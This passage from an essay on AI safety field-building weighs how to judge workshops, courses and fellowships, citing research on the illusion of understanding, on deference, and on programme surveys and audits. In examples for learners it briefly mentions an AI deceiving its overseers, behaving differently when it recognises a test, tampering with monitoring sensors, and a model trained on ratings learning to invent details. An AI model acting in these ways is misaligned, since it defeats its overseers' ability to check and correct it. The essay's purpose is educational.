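A research meeting could lead to new collaborations, papers that would not otherwise exist, or scientists changing their research topic. FAR.AI publishes attendance figures and talk summaries, but apparently no survey of attendees. Tan mentions positive feedback from the New Orleans workshop without giving figures, and calls the event a catalyst that brought alignment into the mainstream. ChatGPT, released a year earlier, is a much more likely cause of that shift.

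Smaller workshops publish ratings. Aiden Ament, who planned a student-run weekend on theoretical alignment, reports an "average net promoter score" of 8.75. This seems to be the average answer, out of 10, to a question about recommending the event. A true net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. Answers of 9, 9, 9 and 8 have the same 8.75 average as answers of 10, 10, 10 and 5, but the first set has a net promoter score of 75 and the second has a score of 50. Neither number measures whether participants did research afterwards.

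The evidence about private conversations is slightly better. In one project, interviewers discussed the risks of advanced AI with AI researchers and contacted them again five or six months later. Of these researchers, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Both figures are self-reported. A workshop could therefore look more than three times as effective if its organizers asked participants only about their beliefs than if they asked about their work.

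Career histories suggest that small meetings sometimes matter a great deal. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving collected several that mention Icecone, an invitation-only workshop on AI risk in 2022. One of the current leaders of MATS met many future colleagues there, though he would probably have stayed in the field anyway, since he had already taken AI Safety Fundamentals and joined the first MATS programme. Aric Floyd, who now presents AI in Context, left persuaded that AI safety was important but less convinced that theoretical alignment was the right approach. Research meetings should have this kind of effect, because it gave Floyd an opinion about the work as well as a reason to join.

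A change of research topic should be fairly easy to measure, because scientists publish their work. FAR.AI could count the safety papers that workshop attendees with no earlier safety publications write in the following two years. It could do the same for people who accepted an invitation but could not come, which is the comparison that one of the Australian organisers preferred for EAGx. The series has been running since 2023, so FAR.AI could combine the people who cancelled from several workshops. It could also check how often two attendees who had never written a paper together did so later.

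### Invited and open meetings

The best argument for small invited meetings is that experienced researchers have little time. Suppose a two-day workshop has 60 potential supervisors, each with time to meet seven newcomers. That allows 420 meetings, or three each for 140 newcomers. With 1,000 newcomers and the same number of supervisors, fewer than half of the newcomers could have even one meeting. The supervisors may also stop coming if they spend both days answering basic questions. The newcomer in London arranged three or four private meetings a day, and thought selection had made people more willing to talk because everyone assumed the others were worth meeting.

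But this selection favours people who already have connections. FAR.AI asks people who want to attend for their position and organisation on its *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, and warns them not to expect a reply. The newcomer in London had already got into a fellowship that accepts fewer than 1% of applicants, and only about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop got an invitation. Someone like Ruth, who works at a bank and knows no researchers, probably needs the introductions more and is much less likely to get them.

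Some speakers return often. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, spoke at the workshops in New Orleans, San Diego, London and Seoul, and at the Californian one described in *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). Stephen Casper of MIT has spoken at four of these five. They may have had good new results each time, but each appearance also makes a speaker better known to whoever chooses the next speakers. Moving the workshop helps bring in other speakers. In Seoul, the programme committee included professors from Korea and China, and speakers came from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Alibaba.

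Invitation-only meetings can also make the field look more united than it is. If organisers invite people who broadly share their views, send them essays by well-known members of the same circle and then poll them, the result will look like agreement among experts. A critic made this complaint about another such meeting, estimating that its guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. This selection bias is a good reason to distrust opinion polls from these meetings, though it matters less when guests come to find mistakes in one another's experiments. The Puerto Rico organisers partly avoided the problem by letting thousands of people who had not attended sign the letter.

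Organisers can keep a workshop small and open other parts of the event to more people. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* reports 129 participants at the workshop, about 250 researchers at an open social event afterwards, and nearly 100 at an unconference, an informal meeting at which many participants give short talks. Horizon Omega, a Canadian non-profit, runs an AI Safety Unconference meant to be open to more people, according to its *HΩ 2025 Review*. The Technical AI Safety Conference in Oxford in May 2026 was free and open to people with no research experience.

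Ruth should start with a conference like the one in Oxford, where she can find out which problems interest her and who works on them. Once she has a result, she can send it to a workshop at a machine-learning conference and get comments from reviewers who don't know her. It would also give her something specific to write on FAR.AI's form.

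## Where newcomers come away with shallow understanding

An experienced researcher can often tell within a few minutes whether a newcomer at a workshop understands her own project. He asks what would have happened if she had changed one part of it, and listens to how she works out the answer. Most introductory courses rarely include such questions. Participants read, discuss, hand in a project and fill in a feedback form, and someone with a shallow understanding can do all of that quite well.

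### Words, confidence and borrowed opinions

Suppose Ruth's BlueDot group is discussing training on human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. One participant says this can fail because of reward misspecification. When Ruth asks what might go wrong with a model that gives tax advice, he says the reward might not capture what we really want. He has named and defined the problem, but he hasn't said what the raters would reward or what the model would learn from it.

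Another participant can explain that raters who know little about tax would reward confident mistakes. She then decides she could design a better reward in a weekend. She understands the mechanism but overestimates how much that helps her design a reward, because she has never written one and watched a model exploit it.

Ruth thinks interpretability is the best way to catch such a model because a researcher she admires thinks so. This is deference, which means holding a view because trusted people hold it, without having worked through the reasons. She may well be right, but if the researcher is wrong, Ruth is wrong too and has no way to notice.

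People can have one of these problems without the others. Ruth may defer because she knows how little she understands, which is the opposite of overconfidence. A facilitator would help her much more by explaining the arguments against interpretability than by telling her to trust her own judgement more.

### Explaining how a zipper works

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002 on how accurately people judge their own understanding. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of the mechanism, answered a question that required knowing it, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again,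 their ratings were lower.

*Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) describes adults as much more accurate in judging their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures than their understanding of how things work. A person can immediately check whether she knows the capital of Peru by trying to recall it, but someone who has used a zipper thousands of times feels that she knows how it works and encounters nothing in daily life that shows otherwise.

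Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, but their result has other possible explanations. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may at first take "How does this work?" as a question about how to use something, then lower their ratings partly because they now understand the question. Wilson discusses another possibility, regression to the mean, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. People who happen to rate themselves unusually high the first time tend to give a more ordinary rating the second time, whatever happens in between. Regression to the mean is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should also lower people's ratings of their knowledge of capitals and film plots.

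The misread question is a more serious objection to the experiment, but course organisers should worry about it too. A participant who rates her understanding of training on human feedback at 6 out of 7 may only mean that she knows what companies use it for. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* gives a similar mistake as one reason why people may overrate what they have learned from a video. Learners assume that if they understand a phenomenon as they observe it, they also understand the mechanism underneath.

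Wilson's own experiments suggest a simple remedy. Participants who explained some devices became less sure of their understanding of similar devices they had not explained, and part of the effect lasted at least a week. So a course could ask everyone in the first week to write down, step by step, how people's ratings end up changing a model's behaviour, and would not need an exercise for every topic. Many would get stuck on the steps between the ratings and the model, and might then read the remaining texts more suspiciously. According to Wilson, writing an explanation lowers people's ratings of their own understanding more than thinking about one does, so a facilitator who only asks whether everyone has understood will achieve little.

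Wilson also describes an experiment in which psychologists made up natural phenomena and told people that scientists understood how they worked. People then rated their own understanding higher, although nobody had explained the phenomena to them. A newcomer to AI safety could make the same mistake if she hears in every session that researchers have worked out how a model might come to deceive its overseers.

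### Easy texts

Clear explanations can have a similar effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* summarises an experiment by the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues in which people without medical training read arguments for medical claims. Some texts contained many technical terms, and others used everyday words instead. Readers of the easy texts agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their judgement and felt less need to ask an expert, even though judging the claims properly would have required the same expertise in both cases.

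Scharrer and colleagues later used articles from real magazines. Fradera's summary for the British Psychological Society describes the participants as 73 Germans with an average age of 34 and a range of educational backgrounds. Participants trusted their own judgement more after reading articles for the general public than after reading articles for experts. Scharrer and colleagues, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, suggest that a simplified account may give readers "a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand", or at least the impression of one.

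Video seems to work the same way. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 students at German-speaking universities four animated summaries of psychology studies, each about two minutes long. Half of the conditions used plain language and half used the original scientific abstract. Viewers of the plain versions found the studies more credible and were more confident that they could evaluate them. Some of the students also saw a four-and-a-half-minute video warning them about this effect, but it made no difference. A presenter's opening warning that the subject is more complicated than it looks probably won't help much either.

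*Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era*, in Chemistry World, criticises the study for its small sample of 73 people. Later experiments with other people and topics have mostly answered this objection, though in one of them the effect appeared only when the text agreed with what readers already believed. Neylon's *Transmission and mediation of knowledge* attributes much of the reaction to the study to one of its premises, that specialists are the best judges of a scientific claim. That premise is reasonable for most medical questions but less helpful for judging whether advanced AI will escape human control, because experts disagree so much that the answer a reader gets may depend on which of them she asks.

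The experiments also measure how confidence changes with the difficulty of a text, not how much confidence is justified. Someone who has understood a text is in a better position to judge it than someone who got lost. Salzmann and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how likely students thought they were to look up the full paper or watch another video. A clear animation about specification gaming may therefore leave viewers too sure of themselves without making them less curious. If they go on to take a course, it can still correct their overconfidence.

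### Confidence that grows faster than skill

Complete beginners are often fairly realistic about how little they know. In 2018 Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning published a series of experiments in which people learned to diagnose fictional zombie diseases. For each patient, participants saw a set of symptoms, made a diagnosis and learned whether it was right. The symptoms were only partly reliable, as they often are in medicine.

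At first participants did not overrate their accuracy. After a few patients their confidence rose quickly while their accuracy improved slowly, so they soon became overconfident. They had probably mistaken patterns in a handful of cases for rules.

Regression to the mean accounts for some of the evidence that unskilled people overrate themselves, but it cannot easily explain this result, because the same people were not overconfident at the start and became so later. If people learn about alignment in the same way, the risk of overconfidence is greatest some way into the course. A newcomer who has just read about four cases of misalignment may see the pattern everywhere and feel ready to say which research plans will fail. Participants in the experiment learned after every patient whether they were right, but someone who predicts how a much more capable AI system would behave may wait years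 to find out.

Students can also misjudge which teaching helps them. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues tested this in an introductory physics course at Harvard in 2019. They randomly split the students into two groups for two class meetings on different topics. Each group had one meeting in which an experienced teacher solved the problems in a polished lecture, and one in which the students tried similar problems together before hearing the solution. The two groups did this in opposite order, with the same handouts. After each meeting, students said how much they felt they had learned and took a multiple-choice test.

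Students scored higher after the active class than after the lecture but felt they had learned less, and both differences were about half a standard deviation. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the effort and confusion of working on a problem as a sign that they were not learning. Students don't experience this in a good lecture, because the teacher never gets stuck.

Feedback forms can mislead even when everyone answers honestly, because participants may misjudge how much they learned. ARENA's participants liked the evaluations week least, but they may have learned more from its uncertainty than they thought. A course that always cut its least popular week could end up enjoyable but teach little. The satisfaction reported in the Shibaura survey is weak evidence of learning for the same reason.

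Nobody in these experiments was studying AI safety. People who study alignment in their spare time may be more willing than most to admit confusion, or less willing because they have read so many clear essays about it. The experiments give good reason to expect a gap between confidence and understanding, but no estimate of its size in a BlueDot cohort or a Harvard class.

### Acting like an expert

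Some people in the field think many newcomers know that they understand little and hide it. In *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who feel like impostors are usually right. A LARP is a live-action role-playing game, in which people act as someone else. His essay is about working life in general and machine learning in particular, but it fits someone with a new course certificate quite well.

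He starts by claiming that a few people in any field have a model of it. They know the main questions and what has blocked earlier attempts, so they can tell which obstacle a proposal would have to overcome. His example is Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. Bengio and his co-workers once designed a network specifically to prevent a known problem, in which training signals grow or shrink out of control as they pass through many steps. People rarely find such a design by trying things at random.

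Wentworth then claims that the median person in machine learning has no such model, and mostly loads other people's networks and adjusts them until something works. Universities still give these people degrees, and employers expect degree-holders to know what they are doing. Only the minority who do know can spot the others, so pretending to know is a good strategy, but people who are busy pretending have no time or permission to learn.

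Wentworth's evidence for his claim about the median person is thin. He called it mostly a "gestalt sense" from years of contact with people in the field, including through course syllabuses, papers, CVs and conversations, some of them at MATS. Another reader agreed with him, based on six months of meetings in a leading professor's group. The professor wanted to know whether he could get a model to do various things, but had little interest in why it did them. The same reader considered the professor an exceptionally good researcher, so people can apparently do excellent work in machine learning without the kind of mental model Wentworth means.

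Wentworth accepts that people can succeed without understanding why. His grandfather was a successful estate agent who had never asked himself why customers came to him. They came because he was active in local politics, and when he withdrew from it in old age, business fell and he did not know why. People can succeed without understanding if they find out quickly what works. Newcomers to AI safety can find out quickly whether a current model refuses harmful requests, but not whether a method will still work on a system that can recognise the test and behave differently.

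The most useful part of Wentworth's reply is his way of telling a model from mere talk, which is to ask whether an explanation, right or wrong, has parts that can be checked. Suppose a neural network learns very slowly. One person says that the training is stuck in a bad solution. His only test is to start again from somewhere else. Another says that the training is moving along a long, narrow valley, bouncing from side to side and making little progress along the bottom. She can look for the bouncing, measure how narrow the valley is, or try a training method that copes better with valleys. She expects these tests to agree, and if they don't, she has to change her mind about several other things.

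A facilitator can listen for whether a participant's explanation leads to a specific prediction. Saying that a model "might be misaligned" does not. A participant who says that the model learned to please raters should be able to add that it will agree with raters more often when they state their opinion before it answers.

Wentworth advises people who feel like impostors to treat learning as their main job and to say openly that they are at an early stage. He also advises them to keep asking questions when an experiment fails mysteriously, until they know what went wrong. This is good advice, but it is risky to follow when applying to a fellowship that accepts 5% of applicants, because an applicant who admits she has no view of her own will compete with others who have learned to sound as if they have one.

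### Easy problems

In a later essay, *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth makes a broader complaint. He thinks most AI safety researchers resemble the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He takes this as given, linking to other essays for the argument, and tries to explain how the field got there.

He argues that much of it is due to selection. Suppose two graduates enter the field through a programme like MATS. Alice works on how to get an AI system to report what it knows even when that would reveal a problem. After a few months she understands why this is so hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and gets some small but visible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If 50 people start like Alice and 50 like Bob, and 10% of the first group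 and 60% of the second stay, five Alices and 30 Bobs remain. Only one in seven of the remaining researchers works on the harder problem, although half of the original 100 started on it and nobody made a foolish decision.

He thinks newcomers also flinch from hard problems. Carol works on the same problem as Alice and realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors its overseers use to check on it. They would then see nothing wrong, and could not fix it by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether she could do without trusting the sensors, has no idea how to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for instance by saying that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the rest.

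Wentworth blames recruitment. He says that newcomers have come mainly from effective altruism groups at universities and are mostly ordinary science and engineering students. In his view, seeing how to approach the hard problems takes roughly the skill of a physicist with a doctorate. He has tried to train people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, better courses would help little, and the field should recruit physicists and let them work largely apart from everyone else.

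Other researchers disagreed with almost every step of Wentworth's argument. One reviewer said that he was wrong about MATS participants' technical background, and that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems one can solve. Another reader compared him to the older researchers in language processing and computer vision who dismissed neural networks for missing the essence of language while the networks kept getting better. Even an organiser of ILIAD, the theory conference Wentworth cites as a good example, thought it silly to dismiss most of the field and described research on debate as vitally important. A more favourable reviewer liked the account of flinching, but thought people can also do great work by following their curiosity without aiming at the central problem.

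The selection argument is the strongest part of the essay because it doesn't depend on assumptions about anyone's intelligence or courage. Wentworth acknowledges that it doesn't show that the easy problems are the wrong ones. For courses, its most interesting implication is that staying in the field is a poor sign of understanding. Alice understood her problem better than Bob understood his, but she left alignment research. A placement rate would count Bob as a success, but it would count Alice only if it included governance.

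The argument about recruitment is much weaker, because Wentworth gives only his own impression of who has the skill he says is required. One reader suggested that AI companies are a more important cause, because they mostly hire good engineers who make quick progress on well-defined tasks. Someone who wants such a job would choose Bob's problem with or without a student group.

### A field that teaches its own readers

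Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), writing from outside the field, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace it to effective altruism, concern for the long-term future and the study of risks to human survival, which drew in overlapping groups of people who gradually became one community. They add that in 2022 a fund connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave this community a lot of money, which helped it grow until the exchange went bankrupt.

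Ahmed and colleagues then examine four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Each both recruits people and produces claims. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums through it, chooses a career based on their advice and goes to work on language models at a company. In her spare time she reads safety research on the same forums, and she might later write some herself for readers who came in the same way. Since members of the community also work in companies, universities and government, they conclude that outsiders need to understand its culture before they can judge its claims.

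The danger for a newcomer is that she may count one opinion several times. Suppose Ruth gives some claim about AI a 10% chance of being true, and thinks a careful researcher would be three times as likely to endorse it if it were true than if it were false. She then hears it from her facilitator, a podcast and a fellowship mentor. If they reached it independently, her odds should go from 1 to 9 against the claim to

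$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3\times 3\times 3 = 3,$$

or 3 to 1 in favour, which is a probability of 75%. If all three got it from the same essay, they count as one researcher. Her odds should rise only to $\frac{1}{9}\times 3=\frac{1}{3}$, a probability of 25%. Nobody has lied to her, but she would be three times too confident.

Every discipline works partly like this. Physicists learn from other physicists, publish in journals reviewed by physicists, and advise students to become physicists. A shared culture doesn't make the claims false, and the paper doesn't measure whether this community is wrong more often than other people. But physics has experiments that can prove the whole field wrong, and there are no such experiments for forecasts about machines that nobody has built. The description also fits the field less well than it once did, because most safety papers at the main machine-learning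 conferences in 2026 had no visible link to a safety organisation, programme or funder.

A course can reduce the problem by telling participants where its claims come from. If four texts in a unit rely on the same argument, the facilitator can say so and add a good critic to the readings. This is harder when a course has to cover the whole field in a few weeks, a format Barak compared to a tasting menu.

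### When to defer

Newcomers can reasonably believe things they haven't worked out for themselves, as everyone does. *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Keil, Stein and colleagues, 2008) describes how adults use a good sense of who knows what to fill the gaps in their own understanding. Someone who has done ten hours of reading will usually get closer to the truth by following careful researchers than by trusting a conclusion she reached recently.

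In AI safety, an "inside view" is a view that someone has reached by working through the reasons for it, and newcomers can feel pressure to have one about everything. Before he became a prominent interpretability researcher, Neel Nanda took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and talked to many people at conferences and in several organisations. He asked the researchers he met how their work was supposed to make a difference. One at OpenAI said that he himself had started without clear inside views and had formed them gradually by thinking and by working among other researchers. Nanda found this very helpful. He accepted a job at Anthropic without being sure it was the best choice, and a few months later he thought it clearly had been.

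Nanda's example supports deferring at first about what to work on, but it is only one case, and a fortunate one. He could form his views at work because he had several job offers and joined a team led by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. Ruth works at a bank and has no colleagues who will argue with her about AI safety over lunch. She can still ask five researchers Nanda's question, why their work matters, and write down where their answers conflict. Then she will know which disagreements she has to think about first.

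The more a decision depends on a newcomer's own judgement, the less it helps her to defer to others. She can take a mentor's word that a project is worth three months of work. But when the first experiment fails, the mentor's opinion of the project won't help her decide whether to repeat the experiment, change it or stop. If she later advises a government, she needs to know which of her beliefs she would still have reason to hold if one famous essay turned out to be wrong.

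A newcomer should also say when she is deferring to someone else. If she says "I think so because Olah does", her listener knows not to count the view as a second, independent opinion. Wentworth's advice to be open about being at an early stage leads to the same habit, so he and Nanda differ less than one might expect. Wentworth objects to people pretending to have reasons, which the OpenAI researcher Nanda describes did not do.

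If everyone in a cohort defers to the people who wrote the syllabus, a mistake in it can go uncorrected for years. A course doesn't need every participant to form an inside view in six weeks, but it is better for each of them to examine one claim thoroughly, ideally a different one, than for everyone to hold the same acceptable opinion about all of them.

### Projects that AI tools can write

Projects used to be a reasonable check on shallow understanding, because a participant who understood nothing could hardly finish one. They are now much easier to finish. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises participants in the organization's 30-hour project sprint to use AI for all of their coding. Vibe-coding means telling an AI system what a program should do and accepting the code it writes, often without reading it.

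BlueDot's main reason for having AI write the code is that 30 hours is too short to learn both programming and research. It wants participants to practise research taste, the ability to choose experiments and learn from surprising results, and this takes many attempts. If AI writes the code in minutes, participants can run more experiments and have more time to write them up. BlueDot also says that productive safety researchers already work this way, so participants should learn to as well.

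This is mostly sensible, because a participant who spends 20 of her 30 hours on a broken data loader will learn very little about alignment. BlueDot's advice is weaker on the worry that the code may not run the experiment she intended. It suggests asking the same model for a summary and further explanations until she is confident, but the psychologists found that confidence after a clear explanation is unreliable. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that easy answers from AI could strengthen the illusion, particularly when people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

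Suppose a participant wants to know whether a model refuses harmful requests more often when the prompt looks like a test. She tries 100 prompts that look like tests and 100 that look ordinary, and the model refuses 30 of the test-like prompts and 10 of the ordinary ones. Her program, written by an AI, discards any answer that isn't in the expected format, including all the refusals. It therefore reports no refusals in either group and no difference between them. If she asks the AI that wrote the program for a summary, she may read that the program removes badly formatted answers, which is true and sounds harmless.

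She can catch this without reading the code if she asks how many answers are left, finds 70 and 90 instead of 100 and 100, and wonders why. BlueDot is right that this skill is different from programming. But the finished project does not show whether she has it, because a participant who never asked would hand in an equally tidy report. Scientists who talked to Nature in 2026 about this way of working were impressed by how much it speeds them up, but warned people to use the tools with caution.

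A small calculation shows how much weaker the evidence has become. The figures are invented. Suppose half of a course's participants understand the subject. Without AI tools, 80% of them finish a good project and so do 20% of the others. Someone with a good project then has an 80% chance of understanding the subject. With AI tools, the shares who finish might rise to 95% and 80%. The chance is now

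$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.80}\approx 54\%,$$

hardly better than the 50% one would have guessed without seeing the project. Participants who don't want to code can write a blog post for the sprint instead, but AI can write that too.

The project may still be worth doing. BlueDot Impact's guide for experienced software engineers recommends a project of less than a week mainly because it helps them find out where their skills are useful. An engineer can learn that even if the result teaches other people little. An employer or mentor who wants to know what she understands should spend ten minutes asking her about the project, such as which result would have changed her mind and what she expects to happen if she halves the number of prompts.

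### A test a course could use

A written test could serve some of the same purpose for a whole cohort. It needs a case that participants have not seen and a question that knowing the field's vocabulary does not help them answer. The following case is invented.

A company trains a model to summarise 200-page accident reports for insurers. People rate the summaries, but they don't have time to read the reports, so they approve any summary that seems clear and complete. The company notices that the model sometimes invents details where the report leaves a question unanswered. A manager proposes to pay the same people for 16 times as many ratings.

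| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model invent fewer details? | Probably. More human feedback gives it a better idea of human values, though there is still a risk of reward misspecification. | No. The raters can't see which details are invented, and an invented detail makes a summary look more complete. More ratings will teach the model this preference more reliably. |
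| When would the manager be right? | If the raters are well trained and represent a range of views. | If the raters could recognise inventions but often clicked the wrong button. Random mistakes average out, and this one isn't random. |
| Suggest a better process and say how the model could exploit it. | Use experts and interpretability to make sure the model is honest. | Give some raters the report, and have them reject any summary with an invented detail. If they check only short reports, because those are cheaper, the model may learn to be accurate only about short ones. |

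The weak answers contain no obvious nonsense, and a tired facilitator might accept them. But whoever wrote them has not worked out what the raters see, and everything else depends on that.

Someone comfortable with statistics can check the first strong answer. Suppose raters approve 80% of accurate summaries, which sometimes have to admit that the report does not give a cause, and 90% of summaries with inventions. The company collects $n$ ratings of each kind. The chance that inventions get the higher average score is roughly

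$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.9-0.8}{\sqrt{(0.9\times 0.1+0.8\times 0.2)/n}}\right)=\Phi(0.2\sqrt{n}),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is again the share of a normal distribution below $x$. With 25 ratings of each kind, this is 84%. With 16 times as many, it is more than 99.9%. The manager's proposal would remove the small chance that the company rewards accuracy by luck.

The same numbers can be used to work out how much checking the better process needs. If a share $q$ of the summaries goes to raters who have the report, and they catch every invention, raters approve $0.9(1-q)$ of the summaries that contain inventions. That is below 0.8 once $q$ exceeds one in nine. If the raters with the report catch only half of the inventions, $q$ has to exceed two in nine. A participant doesn't need this calculation to pass, but she should see that the answer depends on how many summaries are checked against the report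 and how many inventions the checkers miss.

The course could also use the test to measure overconfidence. Before seeing the questions, participants would rate their understanding of training on human feedback and predict their marks. If those who predict 80% average 50%, they are overconfident, which a satisfaction survey would not reveal. To measure deference, the organisers could tell a random half of the participants that the proposal to collect more ratings comes from a well-known alignment researcher, and explain afterwards that it doesn't. If 60% of that half accept the proposal and only 40% of the others do, one participant in five accepted it because of the name. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 100 people in each half, and BlueDot could reach that number within a few rounds of its course.

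Participants would have to answer without AI tools, in a meeting or on a call, and the organisers would need new cases for every round because the answers would soon circulate. They could give one case before the course and a similar one a month after it. The markers should not know when each answer was written, since a marker who believes in the course may mark the later answers more generously. Fifteen minutes for each case would be enough for the three questions.

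## Whether the training changes who does the research

A course could do well on a test like this and still add nobody to the field, because its participants might have been keen enough to learn the subject elsewhere. Most attempts to find out whether training matters start by asking people what brought them into AI safety.

### What people say influenced them

In 2023 Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them for the four most important influences on their careers without suggesting answers, so people could name a programme, a partner or their own curiosity. These are some of the results from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

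| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global or EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MLAB or REMIX, two early bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

In all, 60% named something the team was funding. 80,000 Hours cites this result as evidence that field-building works, though the organization was itself the second most common answer.

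Sixteen times as many people named a university group as named the online course, but this doesn't make the groups 16 times as effective, because far more people may have attended one. If 240 of the 329 had attended a group and only ten had taken the course, 34% of those who attended a group would have named it, against 50% of those who took the course, and the course would look more effective. Nobody has published the actual attendance numbers.

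The course was also new. By the middle of 2022 it had admitted only about 520 people, and the survey mostly captured what had influenced people between 2020 and 2022. Student groups also used the course's syllabus. Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety research, joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group at Harvard and credits the student group that ran it. A survey answer like his would probably count toward university groups rather than the course.

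The team found some respondents through field-building organisations, which are likely to know people who entered the field that way. Respondents also knew that the questions came from a funder of these programmes. The team acknowledges both problems and says it tries to correct for them. It is harder to correct for the fact that everyone surveyed was already in the field or close to it. If 82 people credit a student group, judging the effect of those groups also requires knowing how many of their other members went into other careers.

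Survey respondents can also name an influence that only sped up their career. Julian Hazell, who became a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, calls a career grant and a fellowship very important to his path, but thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. The survey is good evidence that people remember these programmes as important, but much weaker evidence that they would be doing something else without them.

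### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked at how 17 training programmes measured their own effect. They included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, SPAR and the Anthropic fellowship. She used AI to search for what each had published and checked every figure against the programme's own pages.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
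|---|---|
| A comparison with people who did not take part | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

She particularly criticized BlueDot's claim that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". BlueDot did not define an impactful role, say how many graduates it had counted, or explain how it knew. These omissions matter a lot. If a course has 1,000 graduates, 200 answer a survey and 50 of those have new roles, it can report a rate of 25%, even though the rate for all graduates could be as low as 5%. BlueDot's count for the 2022 cohort was better because it gave the number of students and described the method.

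Other high figures appeared only where a programme was recruiting or asking for money. LASR Labs, a London research fellowship, told potential applicants that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, an AI policy fellowship, gave a rate of 70% in an appeal for donations, but did include the underlying numbers, 58 of 83 people.

Thomas-Walters acknowledges that most of these programmes are small and young, and that their staff have little spare time and no training in evaluation. She still thinks they could do much better at low cost, because they already have the scores and contact details of the people they rejected. The audit prompted ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish its impact assessment.

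She also thought that the programmes with the most money shared the fewest details. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, objected that MATS has the most money and tries to publish a lot. So few programmes publish anything useful that it is hard to see a pattern either way.

### AI Safety Camp's outside assessment

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, has small teams work on a research project. It was the only programme in the audit that had paid outsiders to assess it and published the full results. The consultancy Arb Research surveyed participants and looked up what they had done since, focusing on people whose involvement in AI safety rose sharply after the camp. It concluded that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly became researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each.

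Both ends of that range imply about the same cost per participant. If 10% become researchers at $12,000 each, the camp spends $1,200 per participant, and if 5% become researchers at $30,000 each, it spends $1,500. So nearly all of the uncertainty is about how many people became researchers because of the camp.

Arb has no good way to settle this. It warns that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so someone whose involvement rose afterwards may not have needed it. BlueDot claims that its 2022 course brought in most of 20 people out of 342, which is at most 6%. The closeness of the two estimates is not very reassuring, because both rely on an evaluator's judgment of which people who had chosen to apply would otherwise have stayed away.

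The camp chose and paid its assessor, which is a conflict of interest. Kidd believes the camp commissioned the work because it was struggling to raise money, and if so, it badly needed a good result. In its favour, the camp published the estimate least flattering to it. Its budget was between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, so larger programmes should be able to afford an assessment.

### What MATS knows about its alumni

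MATS has published more evidence than most programmes. It surveyed its alumni for a 2024 report, and 46% replied. Of these, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure combines two very different answers, and someone who saw only a small chance that MATS had made the difference could have chosen "possibly". 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

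Thomas-Walters was most struck that about 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated are the most likely to have found another way into the field. But they might not have found an equally good mentor, so MATS could still have changed what they did.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, 106 of whom MATS could match to its more recent cohorts. About 75% of those from the fourth to seventh cohorts had published something since the fellowship, compared with 36% of those from the eighth, who had had much less time to do so. The figures for employers are hard to believe. In the newest group, all 18 people reportedly worked at leading AI companies and 94% at AI safety organisations, so either the categories overlap almost completely or someone made a mistake.

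MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to answer its survey, so it treats the results as an upper bound on its effect. Asked how MATS had helped, alumni mentioned increased research or technical skill most often (32 times), ahead of a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Greater skill can lead to better research, but a stronger CV may only help one good candidate get a job ahead of another.

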